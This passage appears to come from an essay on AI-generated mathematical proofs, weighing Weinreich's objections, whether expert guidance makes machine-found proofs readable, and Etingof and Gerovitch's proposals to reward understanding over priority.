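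Weinreich (2026) objects in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* that Tao's digestion of the proof is itself a report of AI-generated thoughts. He opposes all use of AI in mathematics, and compares people in Tao's position to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters by passing each one's moves to the other. Tao disclosed a more modest use than this suggests, which was to discuss aspects of the problem with a chatbot and confirm several calculations. Weinreich is more convincing when he argues that people need to write mathematics to understand it properly. Tao seems to have benefited from doing so, since he recast the argument in the language of analysis, his own field, but using a chatbot did not prevent him from doing this.

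The Jacobian counterexample was unusually easy to digest because it is so short. Nobody can expect to explain the Riemann proof in a day.

### Whether guidance makes a proof easier to understand

A mathematician's guidance does not necessarily make a proof clearer. Experts guided the Riemann and Euler proofs, and both came out almost unreadable. Claude found its result on two thirds of the zeta zeros with very little direction, and the main idea of that proof fits into a few inequalities. Not all unguided proofs are so clear. Specialists had to work out what GPT-5.4 Pro's argument about primitive sets meant, and Conitzer found his seven-page AI-generated proof so hard to follow that he wrote his own.

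These cases don't show that guidance makes proofs worse, because people are most likely to spend months guiding a model when a problem is very hard, and such problems may have long proofs whoever finds them. Buckmaster also ran out of time. Alpöge did not try for a short proof, and Landymore quotes him admitting, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

In both projects the guidance aimed to find a proof, and Lean accepts any correct proof, however clumsy. Sernau's group worked with Claude towards a different goal and produced a much shorter version within days. A proof's readability may therefore depend less on how much guidance went into finding it than on whether anyone works on the explanation afterwards. Researchers could test this by taking theorems that a model can prove both with and without help and asking mathematicians who were not involved to present each proof to a seminar.

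A person who guides the search knows why it went where it did. Alpöge, for example, can tell other mathematicians that the chains of theta lifts imitate multiplicity in Stepanov's proof, which would be hard to work out from 17 million lines of code. Specialists had trouble with his outline, so this is only a start, but someone who sent a single prompt may have nothing comparable to offer.

### What Etingof and Gerovitch propose

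Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology want the profession to reward understanding more than priority. They expect an end to what they call the "ownership culture", in which mathematicians compete to prove a theorem first and the winner gains a lasting claim to it. McBurnett describes their analogy of a city that uses gold as money until strangers arrive with a philosopher's stone. Once anyone can make gold, it no longer works as money. Etingof and Gerovitch think that work Thurston called "non-credit-producing", such as teaching and improving his notes, should now bring recognition.

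Etingof and Gerovitch propose that universities stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability. Hiring and graduate education would rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring. They also outline research labs where people think together and use AI carefully, checking its output. Mathematicians would use models to repair and formalize the existing literature, and to make a vast library of machine-found results readable. Etingof and Gerovitch respect colleagues who choose not to use AI. Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July 2026, but says his views predate that work.

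Weinreich wants mathematicians to reject AI, but his proposal, like Tao's rule about giving an expert-level talk, would make people demonstrate their understanding to others. Anyone who could show an author's level of understanding of a paper would be entitled to become a co-owner of its ideas, even years after publication. Asking for such a demonstration makes sense now that a model can write the paper. Someone could still rehearse a talk that a model had written, but would have more trouble answering questions for an hour.

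Such tests take a long time. Weinreich notes that explaining a paper in full detail to a sceptical audience often takes an entire graduate course. At that rate, OpenAI's October release alone would fill several hundred courses. Etingof and Gerovitch expect that society will still need mathematicians to decide which questions matter most. Mathematicians will also have to decide which answers are worth explaining in full.
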